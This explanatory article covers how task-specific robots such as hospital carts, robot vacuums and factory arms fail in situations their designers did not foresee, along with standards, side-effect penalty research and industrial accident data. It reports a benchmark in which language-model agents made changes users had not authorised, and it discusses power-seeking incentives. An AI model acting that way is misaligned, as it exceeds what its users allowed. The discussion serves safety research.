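# How task-specific robots fail in situations their designers did not anticipate, and what can be done about it

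## Robots built for one task and the situations nobody planned for

A task-specific robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world to do one kind of job, such as vacuuming floors, stacking boxes or driving passengers across a city. Its designers choose what its sensors measure, which kinds of object its software can tell apart, and what counts as doing the job well. The robot usually works acceptably because most situations it meets resemble those its designers had in mind. An unanticipated situation is one that the robot's design, training and tests did not provide for, whether or not somebody could have foreseen it. In such a situation, the robot may do its task correctly by its designers' measure and still cause harm that a passer-by would have avoided, from a ruined carpet to a death.

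### From sensing to acting

The software of nearly every such robot repeats one cycle, usually many times a second. Cameras, laser scanners and other sensors take measurements. A program sorts what they detect into categories the designers fixed beforehand, and another predicts where each object will be in the next few seconds. A planner then compares the available actions and picks the one that scores best on the objective the designers set. Motors carry out the action, and the cycle starts again. Some designers merge several of these steps into one trained network that does the same work.

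An invented example shows how each step can go wrong. A cart carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward on the fourth floor. Its software classifies everything it detects as a walking person, wheelchair, bed, trolley or "other obstacle". Its objective subtracts one point for each second of delay and a thousand points for touching anything. One evening a patient collapses across half the corridor and pulls her drip stand down with her. Nobody else is nearby when the cart comes round the corner.

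The failure may start with sensing. The cart's laser scanner sweeps a flat plane thirty centimetres above the floor, and the patient lies below it, so the scanner misses the patient and every later step runs as if the corridor were empty.

Even if a camera detects her, the sorting program has to give her one of its labels, and its designers trained it on people who were standing, walking or sitting. Because she is half under a blanket, it could label her "other obstacle", the same class as a laundry bag, which the cart is allowed to pass with a hand's breadth to spare. If the program correctly labels her a person, the software may still forecast a clear path, because people in corridors nearly always step aside, and the cart creeps forward. The motors and brakes may then fail to stop it in time, because the engineers measured the stopping distance on dry linoleum and the floor is wet from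 the burst drip bag.

Even if all of that works, and the software registers a person lying still on a wet floor, the cart can still fail her. It loses four points for driving slowly round her and sixty points for each minute it waits beside her. The designers gave it no way to call a nurse, and calling one would earn no points even if it could. The cart therefore steers round the patient and delivers the medicines on time. No part has broken, and the log records a successful trip. This last failure differs in kind from the others because better sensors would not have changed the outcome.

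### Design domains, shifted data and insufficiencies

Two standards for road vehicles supply most of the vocabulary for such cases. Neither formally covers a hospital cart, but the terms carry over.

Designers state the places, speeds, weather and times for which they built a robot, and these conditions make up its operational design domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, describes examples such as a vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another example is a truck that carries parts by day, on prescribed roads, from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

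Most surprises happen inside that boundary. The cart was in its own corridor, at a permitted hour, below its speed limit. SAE International gives a similar case, in which a driverless vehicle comes upon unannounced roadworks inside its domain and cannot get past. Staying within the domain rules out only some kinds of trouble, such as snow for a vehicle restricted to fair weather.

Distribution shift, a related gap, is a difference between the inputs on which engineers trained or tested a system and those it receives in use. If the cart's designers collected their footage by day and the hospital later dims its corridors at night, the error rate may gradually rise without anybody noticing. A single odd input, such as a patient on the floor, can also fall outside the data. A typical sorting program does not flag such an input. It divides its score among the categories it has, so an object unlike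 any of them still gets a label, sometimes with high confidence.

Traditional safety engineering looks for faults, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. ISO (2022), the international standards body, wrote ISO 21448 for vehicles that cause danger when nothing is broken. It calls the underlying problem a functional insufficiency, which can be one of two types. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers told the system to do, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the system can do, such as the range of a sensor. Either may have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, emergency braking software on a highway misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes.

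In the hospital, the patient on the floor is the triggering condition. The scanner has a performance insufficiency because it scans above her. The objective has an insufficiency of specification because it gives no weight to a person in need. This last term fits only loosely, since ISO traces harm to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, and a cart that drives carefully past a sick woman harms her mainly by failing to help.

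ISO 21448 also sorts the scenarios a vehicle might encounter by whether they are safe and whether the designers know of them, according to a guide to the standard from Ansys, a maker of engineering software. The cart can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A nurse walks towards the cart and it gives way | A freshly mopped ramp, for which engineers set a lower speed |
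| **Unknown** | Somebody leaves a Christmas tree in the corridor and the cart steers round it | A patient lies on the floor |

According to Ansys, the priority is to discover unknown unsafe scenarios so that engineers can address them. "Unknown" here means unknown to the people doing the analysis, so other people may already know about these scenarios. A ward nurse, for example, would have raised the case of the collapsed patient if the analysts had invited her to a meeting.

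Nobody expects the unknown and unsafe class to end up empty. ISO calls for an evaluation of the remaining risk against a criterion the developer sets, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres. The evidence might be a long endurance run without hazardous behaviour. How much remaining risk is too much is ultimately a moral question, and ISO's definition of unreasonable risk reflects this by referring to "valid societal moral concepts".

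A fallback is what a robot does when it cannot safely continue its task. SAE International calls for one when a failure keeps the system from driving reliably or when the system leaves its operational design domain. Neither condition applies to the cart, which has not failed and is still inside its domain. ISO adds a third condition, the detection of a functional insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour. That would cover the cart if some part of its software detected the problem.

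An automated vehicle's fallback is meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its own lane, pull out of traffic first, or drive itself back to a depot. At SAE's Level 4, which includes driverless taxis confined to one city, the system must be able to reach this condition without human help. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in this condition need not be minimal, despite the name.

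### Why the list never closes

A new rule for the cart may need several exceptions. The obvious rule is to stop and ring for a nurse if a person is lying on the floor. But a patient may be on the floor because her physiotherapist has put her there to exercise, or the cart may stop in the path of the resuscitation team. After the engineers add exceptions for these two cases, a colleague points out that the cart could also stop in a fire doorway.

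*Circumscription*, a 1980 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, calls the underlying difficulty the qualification problem. McCarthy had proposed a program that would hold common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic, deduce from them what to do, do it, and then decide again in the new situation. But even simple rules turned out to be impossible to state completely. A person can cross a river in a rowboat if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, and still "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated". McCarthy illustrates this with a man who is given an old puzzle about six people and a boat for two. The man suggests a bridge, then a helicopter. When he is told the official solution, he objects that the boat may leak and, after being reassured about that, that there may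 be a sea monster.

McCarthy proposed replacing the list of conditions with a general rule that the boat can be used unless something prevents it. The reasoner then conjectures that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If those facts don't imply a missing oar or any other obstacle, the reasoner concludes that the boat can be used. A new fact, such as a leak, cancels that conclusion. McCarthy thought that people reason this way all the time and have to. He considered the method a rule of inference in puzzles but only a rule of conjecture in life, where the conjecture is correct only if the reasoner has taken every relevant fact into account.

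A task-specific robot jumps to the same kind of conclusion in every cycle. Few of today's robots run on sentences of logic, but McCarthy argued that it is often useful to describe other programs as if they believed certain sentences. The cart operates as if it believed that a corridor is clear unless a recognised obstacle blocks it. A person at the river who notices the boat riding low will wonder about a leak, even if nobody has mentioned one. But the cart's software can take in a new fact only if its designers provided for that kind of fact.

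McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace a list of what could go wrong, because people settle on the normal picture of a situation before possibilities such as bridges and sea monsters occur to them, and nobody can assign a probability to a possibility they haven't thought of. Engineers partly avoid this problem by counting failures. A million kilometres of driving gives an estimate of how often something goes wrong, without anyone having to name the possible failures in advance. The estimate applies to the roads, seasons and traffic in which the cars were driven.

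McCarthy's qualifications are conditions for an action to succeed, and the cart's delivery did succeed. The cart's designers failed to list the circumstances in which a punctual delivery is the wrong goal. That list is just as open-ended as the list of qualifications, and a better map of the corridor would not shorten it.

### What a courier brings along

The broader human values that people often say robots lack can be quite ordinary. A person carrying a parcel through the same hospital will hold a door for a bed, step out of the lift to make room for a stretcher, and put the parcel down to kneel beside the woman on the floor. She does these things without being instructed to because she already cares about the people around her, and the delivery is fairly low among her priorities. The robot has only the delivery as its goal, so a gap in its instructions does far more harm than the same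 gap in hers.

When her instructions don't cover a situation, the courier can still draw on common sense and concern for other people. These can fail, since people do walk past strangers in distress and do stupid things when they're in a hurry.

Engineers put values into machines one at a time. ISO allows the description of a driving scenario to include values, and its example, "prioritize safety of pedestrians over avoiding monetary damage", settles a conflict that somebody had already thought of.

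In *Moral Machines* (2009), a book on building ethical behaviour into computers and robots, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen say a machine has operational morality when its designers and users have worked out the right answers beforehand and the machine carries them out. One of their examples is a gun with a childproof safety catch. Its designer thought about children, but the gun assesses nothing. A machine with functional morality can itself assess what matters morally in a situation and respond accordingly. Wallach and Allen treat the difference as one of degree, along two scales: how far the machine acts without supervision, and how sensitive it is to morally relevant facts. They place functional morality well short of a person's full moral agency.

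A cart with the rule "give way to beds" has operational morality. To have functional morality, it would need to be able to work out that the woman on the floor matters more than the medicines, without a rule for that case. The cart is high on the scale of autonomy, since it travels the building alone, but low on the scale of sensitivity, since its software is sensitive to almost nothing. Operational morality is also subject to the qualification problem, because designers can settle only the questions that occur to them.

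### Robustness, fallback and richer objectives

Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when conditions change. Engineers make the steps of the cycle more robust by collecting training data from night shifts and wet floors, simulating rare events, and adding sensors that work on different principles. A second camera of the same type would share the first one's weakness, as the software company itemis notes in its glossary entry on ISO 21448. A robust cart would have a scanner that reaches down to the floor, a sorting program trained on people who are lying down, and brakes tested on spilled saline.

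Some situations will defeat the robot anyway, and work on fallback concerns what it does next. Fallback involves detecting the problem, choosing a safe way to stop, and getting help. A runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the working robot, can trigger the fallback when something looks wrong. Help often comes through remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer the robot's questions or advise it without driving it continuously. SAE International describes a vehicle that stops before an object apparently too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. Similarly, the cart could stop short of the patient and show a porter a picture of the corridor.

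Richer objectives change what counts as a good outcome. The cart's designers used speed without contact as a proxy for what the hospital wanted. They could add a penalty for side effects, meaning changes to the world that the objective neither requires nor penalises. They could have the software treat the written objective as uncertain evidence of what they meant. This idea takes a mathematical form when the objective is a number to maximise, which engineers call a reward function. Or they could supply general principles in ordinary language and have a language model apply them to whatever the camera shows. With any of these designs, the planner would still pick the option with the best score, but driving round the patient would no longer score best just because it takes four seconds.

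## The robot vacuum that spread dog mess

Jesse and Kelly Newton lived in Arkansas with their four-year-old son and a young dog called Evie. They had programmed their Roomba, a robot vacuum made by iRobot, to clean the house at 1:30 every morning. One night in 2016, according to KTVU's *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral*, Evie defecated on the living-room rug between midnight and 1:30, and the Roomba started on schedule. Jesse woke at around three because his son had climbed into bed smelling of dog feces.

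The robot had driven through the mess and carried on. Newton described the result on Facebook, and BuzzFeed News' *This Couple Learned The Hard Way* reproduces his account alongside an interview. The wheels left trails 25 feet long, and the dirt reached floorboards, furniture legs, carpets and toy boxes. The machine sat caked in the middle of the floor with its green light on, "like everything's okay". He spent three hours cleaning up. He wrote the post partly to make his friends laugh, so the measurements may not be exact, but the same thing happened to other owners. Chantelle Darby's Roomba did it in November 2014, as Metz reported in *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop*. Darby bought another one and ran it in the daytime, but eventually it happened again.

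A robot vacuum of that generation could cover a floor but could not measure whether the house was clean. Reviewers still grade robot vacuums partly on coverage. The technology site CNET films each run from above and calculates what share of the accessible room the robot visited, according to Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested*. By that measure, the Newtons' Roomba probably did very well that night. Newton's list of soiled surfaces shows roughly where it went.

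The area of floor a robot vacuum covers is a proxy for what its owners want, which is a clean house. On most nights, covering more floor makes the house cleaner because the brushes pick up what the robot crosses. But once the robot hits a soft pile of dog mess, it makes the house dirtier with every further metre. If the Roomba had got stuck under the sofa at 1:35, the family would have had less mess to clean up.

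The sensors of early robot vacuums didn't help either. Lanctot explains in *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, a guide to the methods of the review site RTINGS, that the oldest obstacle sensor on these machines is a movable front bumper, which a heavy object pushes in. Dog mess does not push the bumper in. A robot with only a bumper therefore has both of ISO's insufficiencies, like the hospital cart, because it cannot detect the pile and its objective does not account for it.

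iRobot knew about the problem for years before it sold a robot that could deal with it. Colin Angle, then its chief executive, told Metz in 2021 that the company had been considering ways to detect pet waste for more than five years, including capacitive sensors and sensors for smell. It therefore started considering them around the time of Newton's post, if not earlier.

### One more category

iRobot's repair was the Roomba j7+ of 2021, which cost $850 with its self-emptying dock. It has a front camera and software that sorts what the camera picks up. To train the software, Metz reports, iRobot spent years building a library of pictures. Staff bought all the realistic joke-shop turds they could find online, then made hundreds of Play-Doh models, painted them brown and photographed them in different light and from different angles. Angle thought that every employee with a pet had contributed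 photographs of the real thing.

According to iRobot's announcement, when the j7+ recognises a hazard, it sends a photo to the owner's phone, and the owner can tell it to avoid the object or clean around it. The owner knows what the object is and why it matters, but is probably asleep if the robot is running at 1:30 in the morning. The company also promised to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid pet waste, though the terms in *Introducing our promise to you & your pets* limit the offer to the first year and to solid waste from a cat or dog.

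The repair works for that kind of mess. For Reviewed's *These two robot vacs claim to avoid dog poop*, testers made imitation turds from brownie mix, peanut butter, powdered sugar and milk and arranged them as a maze on a bare conference table. The j7+ had no mishaps in several runs.

RTINGS uses a harder obstacle course, which Lanctot describes as a half-carpeted room with shoes, socks, cables, a steel pet bowl and two piles of fake waste, always in the same places. Each robot runs the course three times and only the worst run counts. Any contact with the waste, however brief, is a failure. RTINGS added this test to its *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021) in 2025 and found that the robot consistently recognised and avoided pet waste, but stayed so far from many obstacles that it left some of the floor around them dirty.

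Other vacuums do much worse. CNET rebuilt its tests in late 2025, and Techwalla reports the results for the first 24 models. The course has six obstacles: three pieces of simulated pet waste, a lamp cord, a pet toy and a sock. Seven models avoided none of them, including the 3i S10 Ultra, whose maker advertises "perfect obstacle avoidance".

The vacuums that cleaned best tended to be poor at avoiding obstacles. The Mova V50 Ultra Complete picked up the most debris, 65% on average, but avoided only three of the six obstacles. Of the models that avoided five, only the Yeedi M14 Plus picked up more than half the debris, and only slightly more. Adrian Dunkley, an AI researcher consulted by CNET, explains that cleaning well requires speed and close contact with the floor, while avoiding obstacles requires slower movement and frequent sensor checks. He adds that manufacturers deliberately relax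 the avoidance thresholds to get more cleaning done. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Dreame D10S Ultra, which picked up 62% and avoided four obstacles, and 24 models is a small sample. But the conflict is unavoidable when a fake pile sits in a corner, as one does in this test, because a robot can avoid it only by leaving the corner dirty. Each manufacturer has to decide how much coverage to give up to reduce the risk of a smear.

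### The next thing on the floor

The j7+ recognises only a few kinds of object, which Consumer Reports lists as cords, headphones, shoes, socks and pet waste. SlashGear reported at the launch that iRobot had left shoes and socks to a later update. A hairball, a dropped yoghurt or a leaking tin of paint could also ruin a carpet, but none of them is on the list. The guarantee covers only solid pet waste, and Reviewed's testers considered a more liquid recipe for their fake waste but dropped it because it might have caused a short circuit.

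Recognizing objects lets the robot pass close to a shoe and stay away from a turd. Lanctot points out that if it instead kept its distance from every minor obstacle, it would miss large areas of floor.

Reviewers' test courses also cover a limited list of objects. Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* uses 24 common household objects and a more chaotic "torture test". A longer list makes a better test, but manufacturers can train their robots on the objects reviewers are known to use, so a high score on those objects is weak evidence of how a robot will handle others.

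Adding categories is still a sensible repair for a vacuum, because a few kinds of object probably cause most of the trouble and the worst likely result of missing one is a spoiled rug. But someone has to keep adding them. iRobot promised that software updates would teach the j7+ to identify more obstacles, but by December 2025 the company had filed for bankruptcy, which Angle blamed mainly on Chinese competition (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘It’s a cage match’*). The approach is much harder to accept when the object missing from the list might be a person, or when a company has to repeat the repair across a fleet of cars, as Waymo did in 2025 and 2026.

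### Putting a price on change

A more general fix would make the robot tend to avoid changing things it has no reason to change. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues describe the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that uses an imaginary cleaning robot as its running example. Suppose its designers reward it for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The quickest way to move the box may be to knock over the vase. An objective that mentions only the box gives no weight to anything else in the room, and no designer can list everything else. The paper calls such damage a negative side effect, and one of its suggestions is to penalise impact on the environment in general. Breaking things is bad in nearly all tasks, so a penalty that worked for one task might carry over to others.

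Impact is hard to measure. A robot that is not allowed to change anything cannot clean, and a simple count of changes would give a moved chair the same weight as a ruined carpet.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposed penalizing a robot to the extent that its action makes possible states of its environment, here the house, harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Pushing a chair incurs a small penalty because the robot can push it back, while smearing the rug incurs a large one because a vacuum cannot get the rug clean again.

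Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the set of all states with a set of other goals. The designer picks N of these, each a reward function of its own. The robot never pursues them. They act as gauges, and an action that moves the gauges a lot counts as a high-impact action. With the penalty written as an average, the robot's score for taking action *a* in state *s* is:

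R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (1/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the robot could collect on goal *i*, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action *a* now and then pursued goal *i* as well as possible. The action a₀ is doing nothing. The difference between the two Q values therefore measures how much action *a* changes the robot's ability to pursue goal *i*, compared with doing nothing. The formula averages the size of that change over all N goals and multiplies it by a weight, λ, which reflects how much the designers care about impact relative to the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a version that also divides the penalty by a scale, such as the size of the Q values when the robot does nothing, so that the penalty depends less on the units the designers chose for the goals.

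Suppose the Newtons' robot had two comparison goals, keeping the rug clean and getting back to its dock. If it does nothing, it could collect 20 points on the first and 12 on the second. If it drives through the mess, it could collect only 4 on the first and still 12 on the second. The changes are 16 and 0, which average 8. Going round the mess changes neither total. Driving through earns 10 points for floor covered, and going round earns 8 because it leaves a patch unvacuumed.

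| Action | Task reward | Average change | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the mess | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Go round it | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With a weight of 1, the robot goes round the mess. With a weight of 0.1, it drives through, as it would have without the penalty. The two options tie at 0.25, but the method gives the designers no way to know whether their weight is above or below that figure. A weight can also be too high. If going round also changed attainable value slightly, say by 0.5, it would score below zero at any weight above 16, and the robot's best option would be to stay where it was all night. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* therefore replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs.

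The method is attractive because nobody had to put dog mess in the formula. But the robot must be able to tell a clean rug from a dirty one and predict what its wheels will do to the rug. A Roomba that detects obstacles only with its bumper would compute the same Q values for both routes and drive through the mess, whatever the weight.

### Trials in a grid of living cells

Early tests of these penalties used small grid puzzles, each with one possible side effect that appeared immediately. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much more complex environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple starting patterns can grow into complex and chaotic ones. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and earns rewards for set tasks. Nothing comes to life or dies in the eight cells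 around the agent, so it can destroy a moving pattern just by walking past.

Small disturbances may also keep spreading after the agent has finished. SafeLife therefore continues running the grid after each episode and averages its state over further steps before scoring side effects, as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains.

*SafeLife 1.0* described relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as promising, but not ready for large environments that change on their own. The following year, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their earlier version drew its comparison goals at random from all possible reward functions over the agent's observations. In SafeLife, the agent would have needed far too much experience to learn how well it could pursue such goals. So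 they trained a network to compress the agent's observations and used the result to generate a single comparison goal. They then compared an agent that pursued only the task reward with one that also received the penalty.

The penalised agent still did its tasks and avoided many of the side effects, with a modest drop in performance. This is a surprisingly good result for one arbitrary goal unrelated to what anyone wants from the grid. A likely reason is that wrecking a large pattern changes how achievable almost any goal that depends on the pattern would be. It is unclear whether the same is true in a house, because a stain on a rug matters enormously to the Newtons but might barely change the score for a goal that a network had generated from camera images.

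*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* instead used SafeLife's own side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent, which could then be reused in new tasks and settings. This works in a simulation whose designers have already defined what counts as damage, but a robot vacuum in a living room has no such signal to learn from.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in office software. It tested 11 language models as agents on 201 office tasks and checked whether they had changed anything the user had not authorised. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks that contained a trap and no ambiguity. A test that checked only whether the agent finished the job would have passed those 12.8%, much as a test of coverage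 would have passed the Roomba. Unlike Turner and colleagues' definition of side effects, the benchmark's depends on whether the user authorised a change, not on how large it was. This fits office work well but requires somebody to specify which changes are authorised for every task.

### Which goals, and compared with what

The penalty worked in the example because one of the two comparison goals was a clean rug. If the designers had chosen only the dock, driving through the mess would not have affected that goal, and the robot would have done it to earn the 10 points. But designers who think of the rug have already done much of the work that the penalty was meant to save them. They could instead choose a large and varied set of goals and hope that some depend on the rug, an approach that the SafeLife result gives some support. However, a varied set also contains goals nobody cares about,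 such as keeping the crumbs where they are, and the robot would be penalized for disturbing those as well.

The comparison with doing nothing is also hard to define. Designers could compare the house with its state at the start of the run, but then the robot would be penalized for changes that people make, and might have a reason to push back a chair that Kelly Newton had just moved. They could instead compare it with the house as it would have been if the robot had never left its dock. But if the robot moves a sock that the puppy would otherwise have chewed, it could lower its later penalties by putting the sock back within the puppy's reach.

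Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the same baseline, on the grounds that it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly and doesn't penalise standing still. But if the robot nudges open the gate of the puppy's pen, it is penalised only once, provided that its forecast runs far enough ahead to include the puppy on the rug. A minute later, the open gate is part of what happens if the robot does nothing, so closing it earns no reward and could even count as a new side effect.

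A robot vacuum can stop anywhere, but doing nothing is dangerous for some machines, such as a car in the middle of a motorway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another reference point, from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy: the performance to expect from an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy's baseline was meant for measuring performance, not side effects, but designers could use it for side effects too. The robot would then have to predict what Jesse Newton would do with the controls at 1:30 in the morning, which is harder than predicting what happens if it stands still.

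People also want some side effects. The formula takes the absolute size of each change, so an action that makes the other goals easier is penalized as much as one that makes them harder. This is deliberate, because counting only losses could give a system an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes. But it also means that a robot is penalized for clearing a blocked doorway. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* counts only the negative changes, which removes the penalty for helping but also the penalty for gathering more power than the task needs. For a vacuum that seems a good trade, since it can gain little power anyway.

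Neither version would have helped the patient on the hospital floor. She stays there whether the cart does nothing or steers round her, so the penalty for steering round her is roughly zero. Calling a nurse would change a great deal, so Turner's version would penalize the cart for the call. The version that counts only losses would not penalize the call, but it would give the cart no reason to make it.

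## The factory arm that took a man for a box

On 7 November 2023, a man in his forties was checking a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, in South Korea's South Gyeongsang province. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots. At about 7:45 that evening, the robot's gripper closed on him and pressed him against the conveyor belt, and he died of injuries to his head and chest.

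Police believed that the robot's sensor had recognised the man as a box, according to early reports such as The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box*, published the next day. The news agency Yonhap reported much the same, and The Korea Times carried Yonhap's account in English in *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023). Foreign outlets repeated it, including Newshub in *Sorting robot crushes man to death in South Korean pepper factory* (2023).

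On 9 November the police gave a different account, reported in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the Goseong police station, said the robot was not advanced and simply moved boxes onto pallets. A second officer, who spoke anonymously, said security footage showed the man approaching the robot with a box in his hands. The robot's sensors are designed to identify boxes, so the box had probably set off the arm. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," he said. Police thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault, according to the Associated Press report that the Daily Herald ran as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

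The accounts agree on the man's job, the machine and his injuries, but not on what made the arm move. The second explanation is better supported because it draws on footage, but it is preliminary. An unnamed officer gave it two days after the death, when police were still examining the robot for defects.

Either the sensor wrongly registered a box, or it correctly registered one that a man was holding. For the robot's design, these explanations differ less than they seem to, because nothing in the police description suggests that the robot could detect people at all. Unlike the hospital cart, which had a label for people but could misapply it, a machine that detects only boxes has no such label. Its designers evidently assumed that any box in front of the sensor would be on its way to a pallet and that nobody would be holding it. If the second officer was right, every part worked as intended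 but that assumption was wrong, which ISO calls an insufficiency of specification.

"Human error" doesn't explain much either. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* says the man was checking the robot's box sensor before a test run originally planned for 6 November, and somebody checking a box sensor will sooner or later put a box in front of it. The important question is why the arm could still move while he stood within its reach. In the press reports, neither officer says whether the robot had a fence around it or whether anybody had tried to cut its power.

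### Fences, gates and padlocks

Factories protect people from robots mainly by keeping the two apart. Most industrial robots do not sense their surroundings, as Murashov and colleagues noted in the mid-2010s, so designers make the surroundings match their assumptions. They bolt the arm to the floor, have the parts arrive at a fixed point, and fence off everything the arm can reach. The steel fence physically enforces the robot's operational design domain, which would normally exist on paper.

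People still have to get in sometimes, so the fence has a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. If the arm takes a long time to stop, the gate may also stay locked until the arm is still. Before the robot can restart, someone has to close the gate and press a reset button outside the fence, ideally where they can see the whole enclosure, in case a colleague is still inside. Where a gate would get in the way, designers may use a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something breaks one.

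For repairs and cleaning, workers are supposed to go further and lock the machine out. They shut it down, disconnect its electricity and compressed air, and padlock each disconnected switch or valve, each worker using a personal lock and keeping the key. They then release any stored energy, for example by lowering a raised arm that could fall, and try to start the machine to check that it stays off. The padlocks stop a colleague who doesn't know that someone is inside from restarting it. In June 2023, a woman was cleaning an industrial robot in Jangseong County, South Korea, when a colleague accidentally operated it and its arm killed her, The Asia Business Daily reports. A padlock on the power switch would very probably have prevented her death.

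None of these measures requires the robot to have any information about people. An interlock works just as well if the person who opens the gate is a child or is carrying a box.

A palletising robot has one gap in this protection, because full pallets have to come out. Designers often put a light curtain across the exit and have the control system ignore it for the few seconds in which other sensors detect a passing pallet. Engineers call this muting. Someone who walks in beside the pallet, or pushes a trolley that triggers the same sensors, can then get inside without stopping the arm. At the exit, the safety system has to distinguish a person from a load, usually using only the order and timing in which a few beams are broken.

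### Maintenance puts people inside the fence

The fence protects people only while they are outside it. Technicians have to go inside for maintenance, often because the robot has already done something unexpected. They may also have to leave the power on, since they cannot test a sensor that is switched off.

The lockout rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) includes a procedure for testing a machine with the power on. Workers clear away their tools and get everyone out of the danger area, and only then remove the locks and turn on the power. They lock the machine out again before going back in. A technician may have to repeat this many times to trace one intermittent fault, and may be tempted to stay inside and watch instead.

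Robot makers also offer a manual mode for work that has to be done close to a moving arm. It limits the robot's speed to 250 millimetres per second, and the arm moves only while the technician keeps the three-position switch on a handheld control in the middle. If the technician lets go in surprise or clenches a fist in panic, the arm stops.

European law also covers almost the same danger that the Goseong police described. Since 2006, the EU's machinery directive has set conditions for any mode in which a machine runs with its guards open. The machine may make dangerous movements only while someone holds down a control, and nobody must be able to trigger them by acting on its sensors, deliberately or by accident. The directive did not apply to the South Korean plant, but holding a box in front of a robot that met the sensor condition would not have made it move in that mode.

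Recorded deaths suggest that such accidents often happen during maintenance. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found 41 deaths involving robots in the US census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance. Seventeen of those descriptions specify the type of maintenance, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

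Several investigations that Layne describes resemble the South Korean case, and in each the robot still had power. In one, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. Another worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. A third was pulling debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated and crushed him.

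Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Better records probably account for some of this increase. From 2011, the census gave its staff much more room to describe each death, and the share of descriptions that name the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%.

In June 2025, an agency worker on a welding line in the Hamamatsu area of Japan leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment. The robot trapped him, and he died in hospital the following January, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau (静岡労働局)'s list of fatal accidents, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026).

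### What the injury figures can show

Robots kill few workers. The 41 American deaths come to fewer than two a year. In South Korea, industrial robots injured 355 people from 2011 to 2020, 29 of them fatally, according to official statistics cited by The Asia Business Daily. Machines caught or pinched the victims in 53% of these cases and collided with them in 34%. The country had 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2021, the highest density in the world.

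Nonfatal injuries are much more common. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims. About 85% were for medical care only, with no more than seven days off work. Over the two decades, the number of claims fell by 51%, and the number of more serious ones by 61%.

Both American studies found their cases by searching short descriptions for words such as "robot", so they missed accidents described in other words. Layne points out that robots have no unambiguous definition and no injury code of their own. The Ohio descriptions were one to three sentences long, and three reviewers had to read 2,399 of them to find the 1,076 that involved a robot. The state's insurance fund covers about two-thirds of workers, and large firms that insure themselves may be missing from the data. The claims also include injuries in which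 no robot hit anyone. About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion and similar strain, such as hurting one's back while loading parts.

Neither study could calculate a rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots. The fall in Ohio may therefore reflect better guarding, a change in how many people worked beside robots, or both.

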